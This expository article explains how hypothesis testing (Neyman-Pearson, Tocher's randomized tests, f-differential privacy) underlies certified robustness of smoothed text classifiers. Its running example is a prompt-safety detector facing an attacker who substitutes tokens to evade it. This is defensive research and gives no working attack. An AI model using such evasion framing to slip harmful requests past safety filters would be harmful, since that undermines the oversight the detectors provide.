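# How hypothesis testing underlies certified robustness for text and other token inputs

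## What a smoothing certificate for text promises

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot overturn a classifier's decision. The method runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and averages the outputs. This average yields a guarantee, called a robustness certificate, that covers every change up to a stated size. Researchers first developed the method for images, where it adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. Text consists of discrete symbols, so it needs different noise and somewhat different mathematics. In both cases the guarantee relies on statistical hypothesis testing, the theory of how well an observer can tell which of two distributions produced the data.

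The running example is a safety detector for prompts. It takes a request sent to a language model and outputs 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless (some detectors output a score in between). The attacker changes a few words of a harmful request to try to make the detector output 0.

### Tokens, edits and the size of the search

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) reports that a vocabulary usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand tokens, and gives a rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. $N$ is the number of tokens in a text.

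The standard measure of an attack is the Hamming distance, also written $\ell_0$, which is the number of positions at which the attacked text differs from the original. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the allowed attacks as a ball around the input, containing all texts at Hamming distance at most $d$. The measure ignores meaning, so swapping "poison" for "soup" counts as one edit, just as swapping "the" for "a" does. It also covers only substitutions, because inserting a single token at the front shifts everything after it and can change every position.

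Checking every text in the ball quickly becomes impractical as the number of changed tokens grows. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the company's open-weight models. A request of 20 tokens (about 15 words) therefore has 20 × 201,087, or roughly 4 million, variants that differ in exactly one token. Two positions can be chosen from 20 in 190 ways, so 190 × 201,087², or about 7.7 trillion, variants differ in exactly two tokens. About 9.3 × 10¹⁸ differ in exactly three. A detector that handled a thousand prompts per second would take some 240 years to check the two-token variants and around 290 million years to check the three-token ones.

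Most of these variants are gibberish, but they could still be attacks. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that if the model is a black box (open to queries but not to inspection), the number of predictions to check grows exponentially even when each position can hold only a 0 or a 1. Attack algorithms choose a small part of the space to search, so when one fails, a better one might still succeed.

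### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing avoids the enumeration by changing the classifier. The original detector $f$ becomes the base classifier, and a smoothing kernel, meaning a rule that produces random noisy copies of an input, supplies the texts on which it runs. Two kernels are standard for text. In the versions that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, use, both treat each token independently of the others:

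- The masking kernel (or absorbing kernel) replaces a token with a mask symbol with probability $\beta$ and otherwise leaves it alone.
- The uniform kernel replaces a token, with probability $\beta$, by a different token drawn evenly from the vocabulary $V$, so each of the $|V|-1$ alternatives has probability $\beta/(|V|-1)$.

At $\beta = 0.25$, a 20-token request loses five tokens on average, and only about 0.3% of its copies are unchanged. Some methods fix the number of masks instead of deciding at random whether to mask each token. Wang and colleagues, for instance, keep a set share of the positions and mask the rest. Masked copies show which positions the noise changed, while uniform copies contain wrong words with nothing to mark them. This difference between the kernels will be important later.

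Let $P$ be the distribution of noisy copies around the clean input $x$, and $Q$ the distribution around an attacked input $x'$. The clean score is the average output of the base classifier over copies of the clean input:

$$p_A = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[f(z)]$$

For a yes-or-no detector, this average is the share of noisy copies that it flags as harmful. The smoothed classifier computes the average for each input and labels the input "harmful" if the average reaches a threshold $\tau$.

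In ordinary classification by majority vote, $\tau$ is one half. Safety work uses far lower values. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, adopted from Chen and colleagues. At this threshold, one flagged copy in about 22,000 is enough to keep the verdict at "harmful". A low threshold makes large certificates easier to get, but it also blocks a harmless prompt if the detector flags its noisy copies even very rarely, so Chen and colleagues calibrated the value on benign prompts.

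The worst-case score $p_{adv}$ is the lowest average output that any allowed attacked input could have, given the available information about the base classifier. This information is usually just the clean score and the range of possible outputs. The certified radius is the largest number of edits $d$ for which $p_{adv}$ is at least $\tau$.

Smoothing helps because changing one token can change the output of $f$ from 1 to 0, but it can shift the distribution of noisy copies only by a limited amount. $P$ and $Q$ overlap, and the base classifier gives the same output on a noisy copy in the overlap whichever input it came from.

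### From samples to a certified radius

Computing a certificate takes three steps. The first is to draw $n$ noisy copies of the clean input, run the base classifier on each and count the favourable verdicts. This step takes nearly all the computation. Delattre and colleagues use 10,000 copies per input, and Chen and colleagues use a million.

The second step turns the count into a lower bound on the clean score. The observed share could be too high by chance, so this step uses a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that exceeds the true value with probability at most $\delta$ over repeated sampling. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that a lower clean score never gives a higher worst-case score, so an underestimate can shrink the certified radius but cannot produce a false guarantee.

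The third step computes the worst-case score from that bound together with $P$ and $Q$, without running the model again.

The masking kernel makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. Suppose the detector flags 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies, with $\beta = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The Clopper-Pearson bound on the clean score is then about 0.987. Now let the attacker change $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$ the noise masks every one of the changed positions, and in that case the clean and the attacked text give exactly the same noisy copy and so the same verdict. For the remaining $1-\beta^d$ of the probability, assume the worst: the detector flagged all of those copies of the clean text and flags none of their attacked counterparts. The score can fall by that much and no further:

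$$p_{adv} \geq p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is just zero.

| Changed tokens $d$ | Chance that the noise masks all of them | Lower bound on the attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.237 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0 |

The same samples certify a radius of three tokens at the safety threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ but not even one changed token under majority vote ($\tau = 1/2$), so a radius quoted without its threshold means little.

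The calculation depends only on $d$, not on which tokens the attacker changed or what replaced them, so one line of arithmetic covers all 9.3 × 10¹⁸ three-token variants. The uniform kernel has the same symmetry, but its noisy copies fall into many groups with different likelihood ratios between $P$ and $Q$, so the worst case takes more work to find.

### The guarantee, and what it leaves out

The finished certificate is a statement of this form: *with confidence at least $1-\delta$, every text that differs from $x$ in at most $d$ tokens has an average output of at least $\tau$ over its own noisy copies.*

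The confidence level applies only to the sampling in the first step. If the lower bound on the clean score is correct, the guarantee holds for all allowed edits at once. At 99% confidence, the sampling has at most a 1% chance of producing an incorrect bound, and this chance does not grow with the number of edits an attacker tries. It does not mean that 1% of edits succeed.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may change its answer when a single token changes, so an operator who computes certificates but then runs the base classifier once on each prompt has no guarantee. The smoothed classifier's output can only be estimated by sampling. The prediction routine of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, abstains when the vote is too close to call, and they warn that an attacker who stays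 just inside the certified radius can force it to abstain often.

A certificate guarantees only that a verdict is stable, and it can be just as strong for a wrong verdict as for a right one. Chen and colleagues add that their guarantees do not cover insertions, deletions, or the safety of the whole system around the detector.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the base classifier works. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any deterministic or random function. Wang and colleagues dispute this for mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different subsets of their parts. On the movie-review dataset SST-2, they overturned more than 30% of the certificates that existing masking methods had issued for such models, and they attribute the failures to the changing routes. The violations deserve attention, but this explanation looks doubtful, because a model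 with input-dependent routing is still one function from texts to verdicts, which is all the proof requires. A more likely cause is the certificate itself. It contains a constant that depends partly on the attacked text, and the procedure estimates this constant from samples when it should use a worst-case bound.

### Where the method comes from

The first certificates of this kind came out of privacy research. Differential privacy randomizes computations on a database so that changing one record barely shifts the distribution of the results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and obtained a guarantee against small changes to the image. Their bound was valid, but the smoothed classifier was always more robust than it showed. Cohen and colleagues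 then found the exact answer for Gaussian noise. For two classes and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and nobody can prove a larger radius from the clean score alone. In the same year Lee and colleagues solved the discrete case with $\ell_0$ attacks, using a version of the underlying lemma that Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, trace to a 1950 paper by Tocher.

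Researchers later applied smoothing to language-model safety. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt, came with a guarantee, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) object in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that it depends on a "k-unstable" assumption that rarely holds in practice. The assumption is roughly that an attack stops working once $k$ of its characters change. Chen and colleagues dropped such assumptions and applied the black-box argument to safety detectors, certifying a detector built on GPT-4o against changes to about two tokens on average. Delattre and colleagues have since extended the black-box argument to prompts that combine text with an image.

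### The vocabulary of testing

The proofs by Cohen and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues both use hypothesis testing. An observer receives one noisy text and has to decide where it came from. The null hypothesis, the default claim, is that the text is a noisy copy of the clean input, drawn from $P$. The alternative is that it is a noisy copy of the attacked input, drawn from $Q$. A test is a rule that decides, for each possible text, whether to reject the null.

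Such a rule can make two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting the null when it is true, which here means blaming the attacker for a text that came from $P$. A type II error is keeping the null when the alternative is true. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true, or one minus the probability of a type II error. An observer can always gain power by rejecting more readily, but this leads to more type I errors. The overlap of $P$ and $Q$ limits how much power any test can have at a fixed probability of type I error.

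A yes-or-no detector sorts noisy texts into two groups, just as a test of $P$ against $Q$ does, and the worst-case base classifier for the smoothed detector is the most powerful such test. Nobody runs this test when computing a certificate, and its error rates are separate from the $\delta$ of the confidence bound.

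## Why the worst case is an optimal hypothesis test

A certificate depends only on the clean score $p_A$ and the range of the detector's outputs, so the proof has to cover every function with the same clean score and output range. The worst of these functions is the most powerful test of $P$ against $Q$.

### From one detector to every possible function

Let $h$ be any function that gives each noisy text $z$ a value between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no detector is such a function, with values 0 and 1 only. A detector that makes random choices of its own also fits, if $h(z)$ is the probability that it flags $z$. Now fix one attacked input $x'$, which also fixes $Q$, and solve this problem:

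$$\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[h(z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[h(z)] = p_A,\qquad 0\le h(z)\le 1$$

The real base classifier $f$ is one of the candidates because it meets the constraint: $p_A$ is by definition its average under $P$. The minimum over all candidates therefore cannot be higher than $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$, the true score of the attacked input. This makes the minimum a valid lower bound on the real detector's score, whatever its architecture. Chen and colleagues then take the smallest such minimum over all allowed attacks, which for the masking and uniform kernels means checking one attack of each size.

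Under this relaxation, the function $h$ need not resemble a language model, treat similar texts alike or respond to meaning. It can also differ from attack to attack, whereas a real detector is the same function for all of them. The standard certificate uses only the clean score. Extra measurements would rule out some candidate functions and so raise the bound. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes measuring the detector's average under several noise distributions during certification, while the deployed classifier keeps using only one.

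### The same problem as a test

Let $H_0$ be the null hypothesis that the observer's noisy text came from $P$, and $H_1$ the alternative that it came from $Q$. Any function $h$ defines a test of these hypotheses: on seeing $z$, reject $H_0$ with probability $1-h(z)$. The errors of this test are

$$\text{type I: } \mathbb{E}_P[1-h] = 1-p_A, \qquad \text{type II: } \mathbb{E}_Q[h].$$

The constraint on the clean score fixes the type I error, and the worst case minimizes the type II error. The most powerful test also minimizes the type II error at a fixed type I error, so it is the worst case.

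| In the certificate | In the test |
|---|---|
| Candidate function $h$ | Test that rejects $H_0$ with probability $1-h(z)$ |
| Clean score $p_A$ | One minus the type I error |
| Score of the attacked input under $h$ | Type II error |
| Lowest possible score of the attacked input | Type II error of the most powerful test |
| That score is at least $\tau$ | No test at this level has power above $1-\tau$ |

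As the last row shows, a certificate holds when the noise makes the clean and attacked inputs so hard to tell apart that an edit cannot change the prediction.

The test for the masking kernel can be worked out by hand. Take $\beta = 0.25$, one changed token and a clean score of 0.987, so that the observer may wrongly reject $H_0$ with probability 0.013. With probability 0.75 the changed position stays unmasked, and the observer sees either the original token or its replacement and knows which input the text came from. With probability 0.25 the position is masked, and the text carries no information about its origin. The observer does best to use the entire error allowance of 0.013 on these masked texts, which adds 0.013 to the power. The total power is 0.75 + 0.013 = 0.763, so the type II error is 0.237, the same bound that the direct masking argument gives.

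Papers differ in their conventions. Lee and colleagues, for example, call $p_A$ itself the significance level and divide the probability under $P$ by the probability under $Q$. Their test rejects $H_0$ with probability $h$, so the worst case is the least powerful test at level $p_A$. Swapping "reject" and "keep" turns it into the most powerful test at level $1-p_A$ and gives the same bound.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

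Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the form of the most powerful test in 1933. The test depends only on the likelihood ratio $L(z) = Q(z)/P(z)$, which is large for texts more typical of the attacked input and infinite for texts that only $Q$ can produce.

**Lemma.** For a cutoff $t > 0$, let $h^*(z) = 1$ if $L(z) \le t$ and $h^*(z) = 0$ otherwise. Then every $h$ with values in $[0,1]$ and $\mathbb{E}_P[h] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[h^*]$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}_Q[h] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[h^*]$.

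So if some cutoff $t$ gives $h^*$ a clean score of exactly $p_A$, then $h^*$ is a worst case, and the bound is the probability under $Q$ that the likelihood ratio is at most $t$. For the safety detector, the worst function flags noisy texts that are relatively typical of the clean prompt and passes those that are relatively typical of the attacked prompt.

An exchange argument shows what the worst-case function looks like. Suppose $h$ gives some weight to a text $z_1$ with likelihood ratio 3 and less than full weight to a text $z_2$ with likelihood ratio 0.5. We can lower $h(z_1)$ until the clean score drops by 0.001, then raise $h(z_2)$ to restore the clean score. The attacked score loses 3 × 0.001 and gains 0.5 × 0.001, a net drop of 0.0025. In general, moving an amount $m$ of clean probability from a ratio $a$ to a smaller ratio $b$ lowers the attacked score by $m(a-b)$. A function that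 still allows such an exchange therefore cannot be the worst case. The worst-case function must have a cutoff, with $h = 1$ on every text whose ratio is below it and $h = 0$ on every text whose ratio is above it.

A short inequality carries out all the exchanges at once, and it is the core of the proof that Cohen and colleagues give. For every text $z$,

$$\big(h(z)-h^*(z)\big)\big(Q(z)-t\,P(z)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

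To see this, check the two cases. Where $L(z) \le t$, the function $h^*$ is 1, so the first factor is zero or negative, and so is the second. Where $L(z) > t$, the function $h^*$ is 0, so neither factor is negative. Summing over all texts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h^*]\ \ge\ t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[h]-\mathbb{E}_P[h^*]\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

which is the lemma. For continuous noise, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. The proof uses nothing about $h$ except that its values lie between 0 and 1. It also needs the clean score only to be *at least* that of $h^*$, so a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ is enough.

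A cutoff that gives a clean score of exactly $p_A$ may not exist. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) rules this out by stating the lemma with the condition that, for every value of the likelihood ratio, the set of points with exactly that ratio has probability zero. Gaussian noise meets this condition for any nonzero shift, but token noise does not, because many noisy texts share the same ratio. The worst function for token noise may then have to take a value strictly between 0 and 1 on one group of texts with the same ratio.

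### Gaussian noise, the case without ties

Gaussian noise applies to images and other numerical inputs, and it is the easiest setting in which to see the lemma at work. Let $P$ be a normal distribution centred on the clean input $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The attacker shifts the input by a vector $v$ of length $r$ (the ordinary Euclidean, or $\ell_2$, distance), so $Q$ is the same distribution centred on $x+v$. Dividing the two densities cancels the quadratic terms and leaves

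$$L(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{v\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio depends only on the position of $z$ along the direction of the attack, which reduces a problem in perhaps 150,000 pixel dimensions to one dimension. This position, in units of the noise's standard deviation, is $u = v\cdot(z-x)/(r\sigma)$. It is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 under $P$ and $r/\sigma$ under $Q$.

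Since $L$ increases with $u$, a cutoff on the ratio is the same as a cutoff $c$ on $u$. The worst function is 1 where $u \le c$ and 0 beyond. Its clean score is $\Phi(c)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so matching the known clean score requires $c = \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The probability of the same region under $Q$ is the certificate:

$$p_{adv} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

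For a clean score of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the attacker moves the input by $r = 0.5$, the attacked score is at least $\Phi(0.28)$, or about 0.61, so the majority verdict stays the same. Setting $p_{adv} = 1/2$ gives the certified radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, here about 0.64. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white or 100 pixels by about a tenth of the range.

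The worst function here is a linear classifier whose flat boundary is at right angles to the attack. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a two-class base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. For a deep network with a curved boundary, the certified radius can be very conservative.

With more than two classes, a second version of the lemma limits how far a rival class's probability can rise, just as the first limits how far the leading class's probability can fall. If the strongest rival has probability at most $p_B$ on the noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues obtain the radius $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. When the leading class has probability 0.6 and no rival exceeds 0.05, this radius is about 0.95$\sigma$. The two-class formula, which treats the remaining 0.4 as a single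 rival, gives only 0.25$\sigma$.

The certificate depends on the distance $r$ and the noise level $\sigma$ only through their ratio, $r/\sigma$. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the radius at a fixed clean score, but the score changes too, because the noise also hides information the classifier uses. The smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of clean ImageNet photographs at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

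### The certificate curve as a privacy guarantee

The certificate curve, which gives the worst-case score for every possible clean score, has a second life in privacy research. There, an observer sees the output of a randomized computation and tries to work out which of two neighbouring databases went in. The *trade-off function* $T(\alpha)$ is the smallest type II error of any test whose type I error is $\alpha$. By the dictionary, for a fixed attack,

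$$p_{adv} = T(1-p_A).$$

For Gaussian noise, $T(\alpha) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - r/\sigma)$, and putting in $\alpha = 1-p_A$ returns the certificate.

Dong, Roth and Su used this function to define *f*-differential privacy, where *f* is a curve, not the base classifier. A randomized mechanism is *f*-differentially private if the trade-off function for every pair of neighbouring inputs lies on or above *f*. In smoothing, the mechanism is the kernel and the neighbours are texts at most $d$ edits apart. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, restate the resulting bound, which they credit to Lyu and colleagues. If the kernel is *f*-differentially private, the worst-case score is at least $f(1-p_A)$.

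Every trade-off function is convex and non-increasing, so the certificate curve for a given attack rises with the clean score and gets steeper towards the right. The guaranteed score never exceeds the clean score. The curve's slope at any point is the cutoff $t$ of the worst test, because a slightly higher clean score adds texts whose likelihood ratio is $t$. In the Gaussian example with $r = \sigma$, a clean score of 0.5 guarantees 0.16, a score of 0.9 guarantees 0.61 and a score of 0.99 guarantees 0.91. At 0.9 the slope is about 2.2, so one extra percentage point of clean score adds a little over two points to the guaranteed score.

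Using a single *f* curve can weaken the certificate when the attacker can make several kinds of edit. Saxena and colleagues study changes to a training set, where 100 changes may be any mixture of additions and removals, and each mixture has its own trade-off function. The curve *f* must be convex and lie below all of these functions, but their pointwise minimum need not be convex. They therefore certify each mixture separately and take the worst result. For the masking and uniform kernels, all attacks of the same size have the same trade-off function, so this problem does not arise among them.

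The older definition of differential privacy uses two numbers in place of a curve. Privacy researchers usually call them epsilon and delta, but $\gamma$ stands in for the second here, because $\delta$ is already the error of a confidence bound. The definition requires, for every set $B$ of outputs,

$$P(B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, Q(B) + \gamma.$$

The same inequality holds for averages of any function between 0 and 1, so $p_A \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{adv} + \gamma$, or

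$$p_{adv} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}(p_A-\gamma).$$

As a function of $p_A$, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope $e^{-\varepsilon}$ that lies nowhere above the certificate curve. If $\gamma(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest value of $\gamma$ that works for a given $\varepsilon$, the line touches the curve. Saxena and colleagues show that taking the best line at each point, over all real values of $\varepsilon$, recovers the whole curve:

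$$T(1-p_A) = \sup_{\varepsilon}\ e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_A-\gamma(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Negative values of $\varepsilon$, though odd in a privacy definition, are the ones that matter for a confident detector because only they give slopes above 1. Using a negative $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to applying the usual inequality to the "harmless" verdicts with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. In the Gaussian example with $p_A = 0.9$ and $r = \sigma$, the best line has $\varepsilon \approx -0.78$.

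### What the looser bounds throw away

The best known of these lines is the one at $\varepsilon = 0$. It gives the total variation bound,

$$p_{adv} \ge p_A - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of texts. The bound is easy to prove and to remember. It keeps only one number about the pair of distributions and ignores how strongly a text points to $P$ or $Q$, beyond which of the two makes it more likely. For Gaussian noise, Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give the distance as $2\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1$. With $r = \sigma$ it is 0.38, so a clean score of 0.9 guarantees 0.52, compared with the exact 0.61.

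The total variation bound is exact for some kinds of noise. For the masking kernel, the total variation distance is $1-\beta^d$, so the bound is $p_A-(1-\beta^d)$, cut off at zero. Lee and colleagues found that the bound is also exact for noise that shifts every coordinate by an amount drawn evenly from an interval. In both cases, a noisy copy either identifies which input it came from or is equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is always 0, 1 or infinity, with no intermediate values for the bound to ignore. The uniform kernel does have intermediate ratios, so total variation can understate its certificate.

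Lecuyer and colleagues used one privacy pair with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, chosen to give the largest radius. Their bound is loose for two reasons. A single pair gives only one of the lines (or two, when the proof also uses the inequality with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged), and the textbook formula for the Gaussian pair places that line too low. At $r = \sigma$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.76$, while the smallest valid value is about 0.13. Differential privacy in its full trade-off form avoids both problems and gives the exact certificate.

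A third family of bounds uses *f*-divergences, which are measures of how far apart two distributions are. Each comes from a convex function $g$ with $g(1) = 0$:

$$D_g(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[g(L(z))\big]$$

The *f* in "*f*-divergence" is again unrelated to the detector. The best-known *f*-divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with $g(u) = u\log u$. The bounds hold because processing data cannot increase a divergence. A detector turns each noisy text into a verdict, so the divergence between its verdicts on the attacked and clean inputs is at most $D_g(Q\,\|\,P)$. For a yes-or-no detector, $p_{adv}$ is therefore at least the smallest $q$ for which the divergence of a coin with bias $q$ from a coin with bias $p_A$ is at most $D_g(Q\,\|\,P)$.

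In the Gaussian example with $r = \sigma$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is $r^2/2\sigma^2 = 0.5$. For a clean score of 0.9, the smallest $q$ this divergence allows is about 0.505, a slightly weaker bound than total variation gives.

In 2020, Dvijotham and colleagues turned this idea into a general framework, which Rose and Oprea restate and extend. It replaces the actual distribution $Q$ with the set of all distributions whose divergence from $P$ stays under a limit, and certifies against the whole set. This keeps only an average of the likelihood ratios. The bound is loose for most divergences because the set includes distributions that no permitted attack could produce.

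The exceptions are the hockey-stick divergences. Apart from a constant, their function $g$ is flat up to a bend at a chosen likelihood ratio, then rises in a straight line. These divergences measure the same quantity as the privacy function $\gamma(\varepsilon)$, so each corresponds to one line under the certificate curve. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that two of them, one for the leading class and one for its rival, are enough to recover the optimal certificate when their bends are suitably chosen. The right bends depend on the clean score, so a divergence fixed in advance usually does not give the optimal certificate.

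The differences are large in practice. The table gives the certified radius for a two-class majority vote under Gaussian noise, in multiples of $\sigma$. The third row uses a bound that Li and colleagues derived in 2018 from Rényi divergences, a family that includes Kullback-Leibler. For each clean score, it uses the divergence in that family that gives the best bound. Cohen and colleagues rederive this bound and the privacy bound in the same notation.

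| Method | $p_A = 0.9$ | $p_A = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy pair with the textbook formula | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Total variation | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Rényi divergence | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Neyman-Pearson (exact) | 1.28 | 2.33 |

The total variation bound certifies a slightly larger radius than the Rényi bound at a clean score of 0.9, but a much smaller one at 0.99. For a majority vote, its radius never exceeds about 1.35$\sigma$, even with a perfect clean score, whereas the exact radius grows without limit as the clean score approaches 1. For a good detector, the choice of inequality can matter as much as a lot of extra training.

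Loose divergences remain in use because they are easy to combine. Rose and Oprea certify whole training procedures, in which each model trains on $k$ examples drawn from $n$, with noise added to each example. The resulting distribution is a mixture of $n^k$ parts, and its likelihood ratios are too complicated to sort. Rényi divergences add up over independent sources of noise, and a mixture's divergence can be bounded using the divergences of its parts. Even so, Rose and Oprea recommend hockey-stick divergences wherever they can be computed. In a related approach, Saxena and colleagues combine the functions $\gamma(\varepsilon)$ of different mechanisms numerically, which keeps the entire curve up to numerical error.

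Token substitution under the masking or uniform kernel does not need these methods. The noise acts on each position independently, so the unchanged positions cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio then depends only on the $d$ changed tokens and takes few distinct values, so finding the exact worst case takes little computation.

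## Ties in discrete noise and the need for randomized tests

With token noise, usually no cutoff in the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives a clean score of exactly $p_A$. The likelihood ratio takes only a few values, each with positive probability, so the clean score changes only in jumps as the cutoff rises.

This problem arose in the masking example with one changed token. At a clean score of 0.987, the observer has to reject about 5% of the texts whose changed position is masked, but those texts all have a ratio of 1, so any cutoff rejects either all of them or none.

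### Why a cutoff misses most clean scores

Statisticians call a single value with positive probability an atom. Two noisy texts with the same likelihood ratio are tied.

A one-token text can show the effect of ties. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, the clean text is "poison", and the attacker replaces it with "soup". The uniform kernel with $\beta = 0.6$ keeps a word with probability 0.4 and turns it into each of the other three with probability 0.2.

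| Noisy text | Probability under $P$ | Probability under $Q$ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| tea | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| rice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| soup | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

"Tea" and "rice" are tied at a ratio of 1, so the ratios 0.5, 1 and 2 have total clean probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A cutoff below 0.5 flags nothing. Raising it to 0.5 adds "poison", raising it to 1 adds both tied words, and raising it to 2 adds "soup". A cutoff can therefore produce only the clean scores 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.

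Now suppose the detector's clean score is 0.7. Rounding up to 0.8 would give a false guarantee that the attacked score is at least 0.6. For example, a detector that outputs 1 on "poison", 0.75 on "tea" and "rice", and 0 on "soup" has a clean score of 0.7 but an attacked score of only 0.5. Rounding down to 0.4 is safe, because the lemma only requires the detector's clean score to be at least as high as the cutoff function's, but it guarantees an attacked score of only 0.2.

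Allowing all yes-or-no functions, not only those with a cutoff, does not solve the problem. Every word has a clean probability of 0.4 or 0.2, so the clean score of a yes-or-no function can only be a multiple of 0.2. To reach some of these scores, the function must also flag words out of likelihood-ratio order. For a clean score of 0.2, it must flag exactly one of "tea", "rice" and "soup", which gives an attacked score of at least 0.2. A function that outputs 0.5 on "poison" and 0 elsewhere has the same clean score but an attacked score of 0.1. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, a chapter of their textbook on hypothesis testing, describe both difficulties for discrete data in general. A test may be unable to reach the exact error level, or may reach it only by breaking the order of the likelihood ratios.

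Ties remain even with a realistic vocabulary. If the attacker changes one token, the likelihood ratio depends only on whether the noisy copy shows the original token, the replacement or some other token at that position, so it takes three values at any vocabulary size. With $\beta = 0.25$ and the 201,088 tokens of OpenAI's open-weight models, a noisy copy of the clean text shows the original token there with probability 0.75, the replacement with probability of about 1.2 millionths, and some other token with probability almost exactly 0.25. With $d$ changed tokens, each changed position multiplies the ratio by $\rho$, 1 or $1/\rho$ for a fixed factor $\rho$, so the product takes at most $2d+1$ values. For three changed tokens in a 20-token request, the roughly $10^{106}$ possible noisy texts have only seven distinct likelihood ratios.

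### A coin at the boundary

The classical remedy is a randomized test, which decides some borderline outcomes at random with a chosen probability. K. D. Tocher worked out the discrete case in 1950, giving each outcome a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis instead of a yes or no. With the outcomes sorted by likelihood ratio, the best test always rejects on the first few, rejects with some intermediate probability on the next, and never rejects on the others. Lehmann and Romano describe this intermediate step as splitting the next point so that the test includes only a portion of it.

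For the certificate, the complete form of the worst-case function has three cases:

$$h^*(z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L(z)<t\\ \kappa & \text{if } L(z)=t\\ 0 & \text{if } L(z)>t\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_A-P(L<t)}{P(L=t)}$$

Here $t$ is the smallest likelihood ratio at which $P(L\le t)$ reaches $p_A$, and $P(L<t)$ is the clean probability of all texts with a ratio below $t$. The numerator of $\kappa$ is the part of the clean score $p_A$ that remains after $h^*$ flags those texts, and the denominator is the clean probability of the texts tied at $t$, which must make up the remainder.

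The attacked score of this function is the certificate:

$$p_{adv}=Q(L<t)+t\,\big(p_A-P(L<t)\big)$$

The factor $t$ appears because, within the tied group, every unit of clean probability comes with $t$ units of attacked probability.

The proof from the last section hardly changes. It uses the inequality $(h-h^*)(Q-tP)\ge 0$ for every noisy text. On a tied text, $Q-tP=0$, so the inequality holds for any value of $h^*$. We need the coin only to bring the clean score to exactly $p_A$.

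For the same reason, the worst-case function can assign any outputs within the tied group that give the right total. Lehmann and Romano prove that the optimal test is unique except on the boundary, where a constant value always suffices. In the toy case with a clean score of 0.7, outputs of 0.75 on both "tea" and "rice" do exactly as much damage as an output of 1 on one word and 0.5 on the other.

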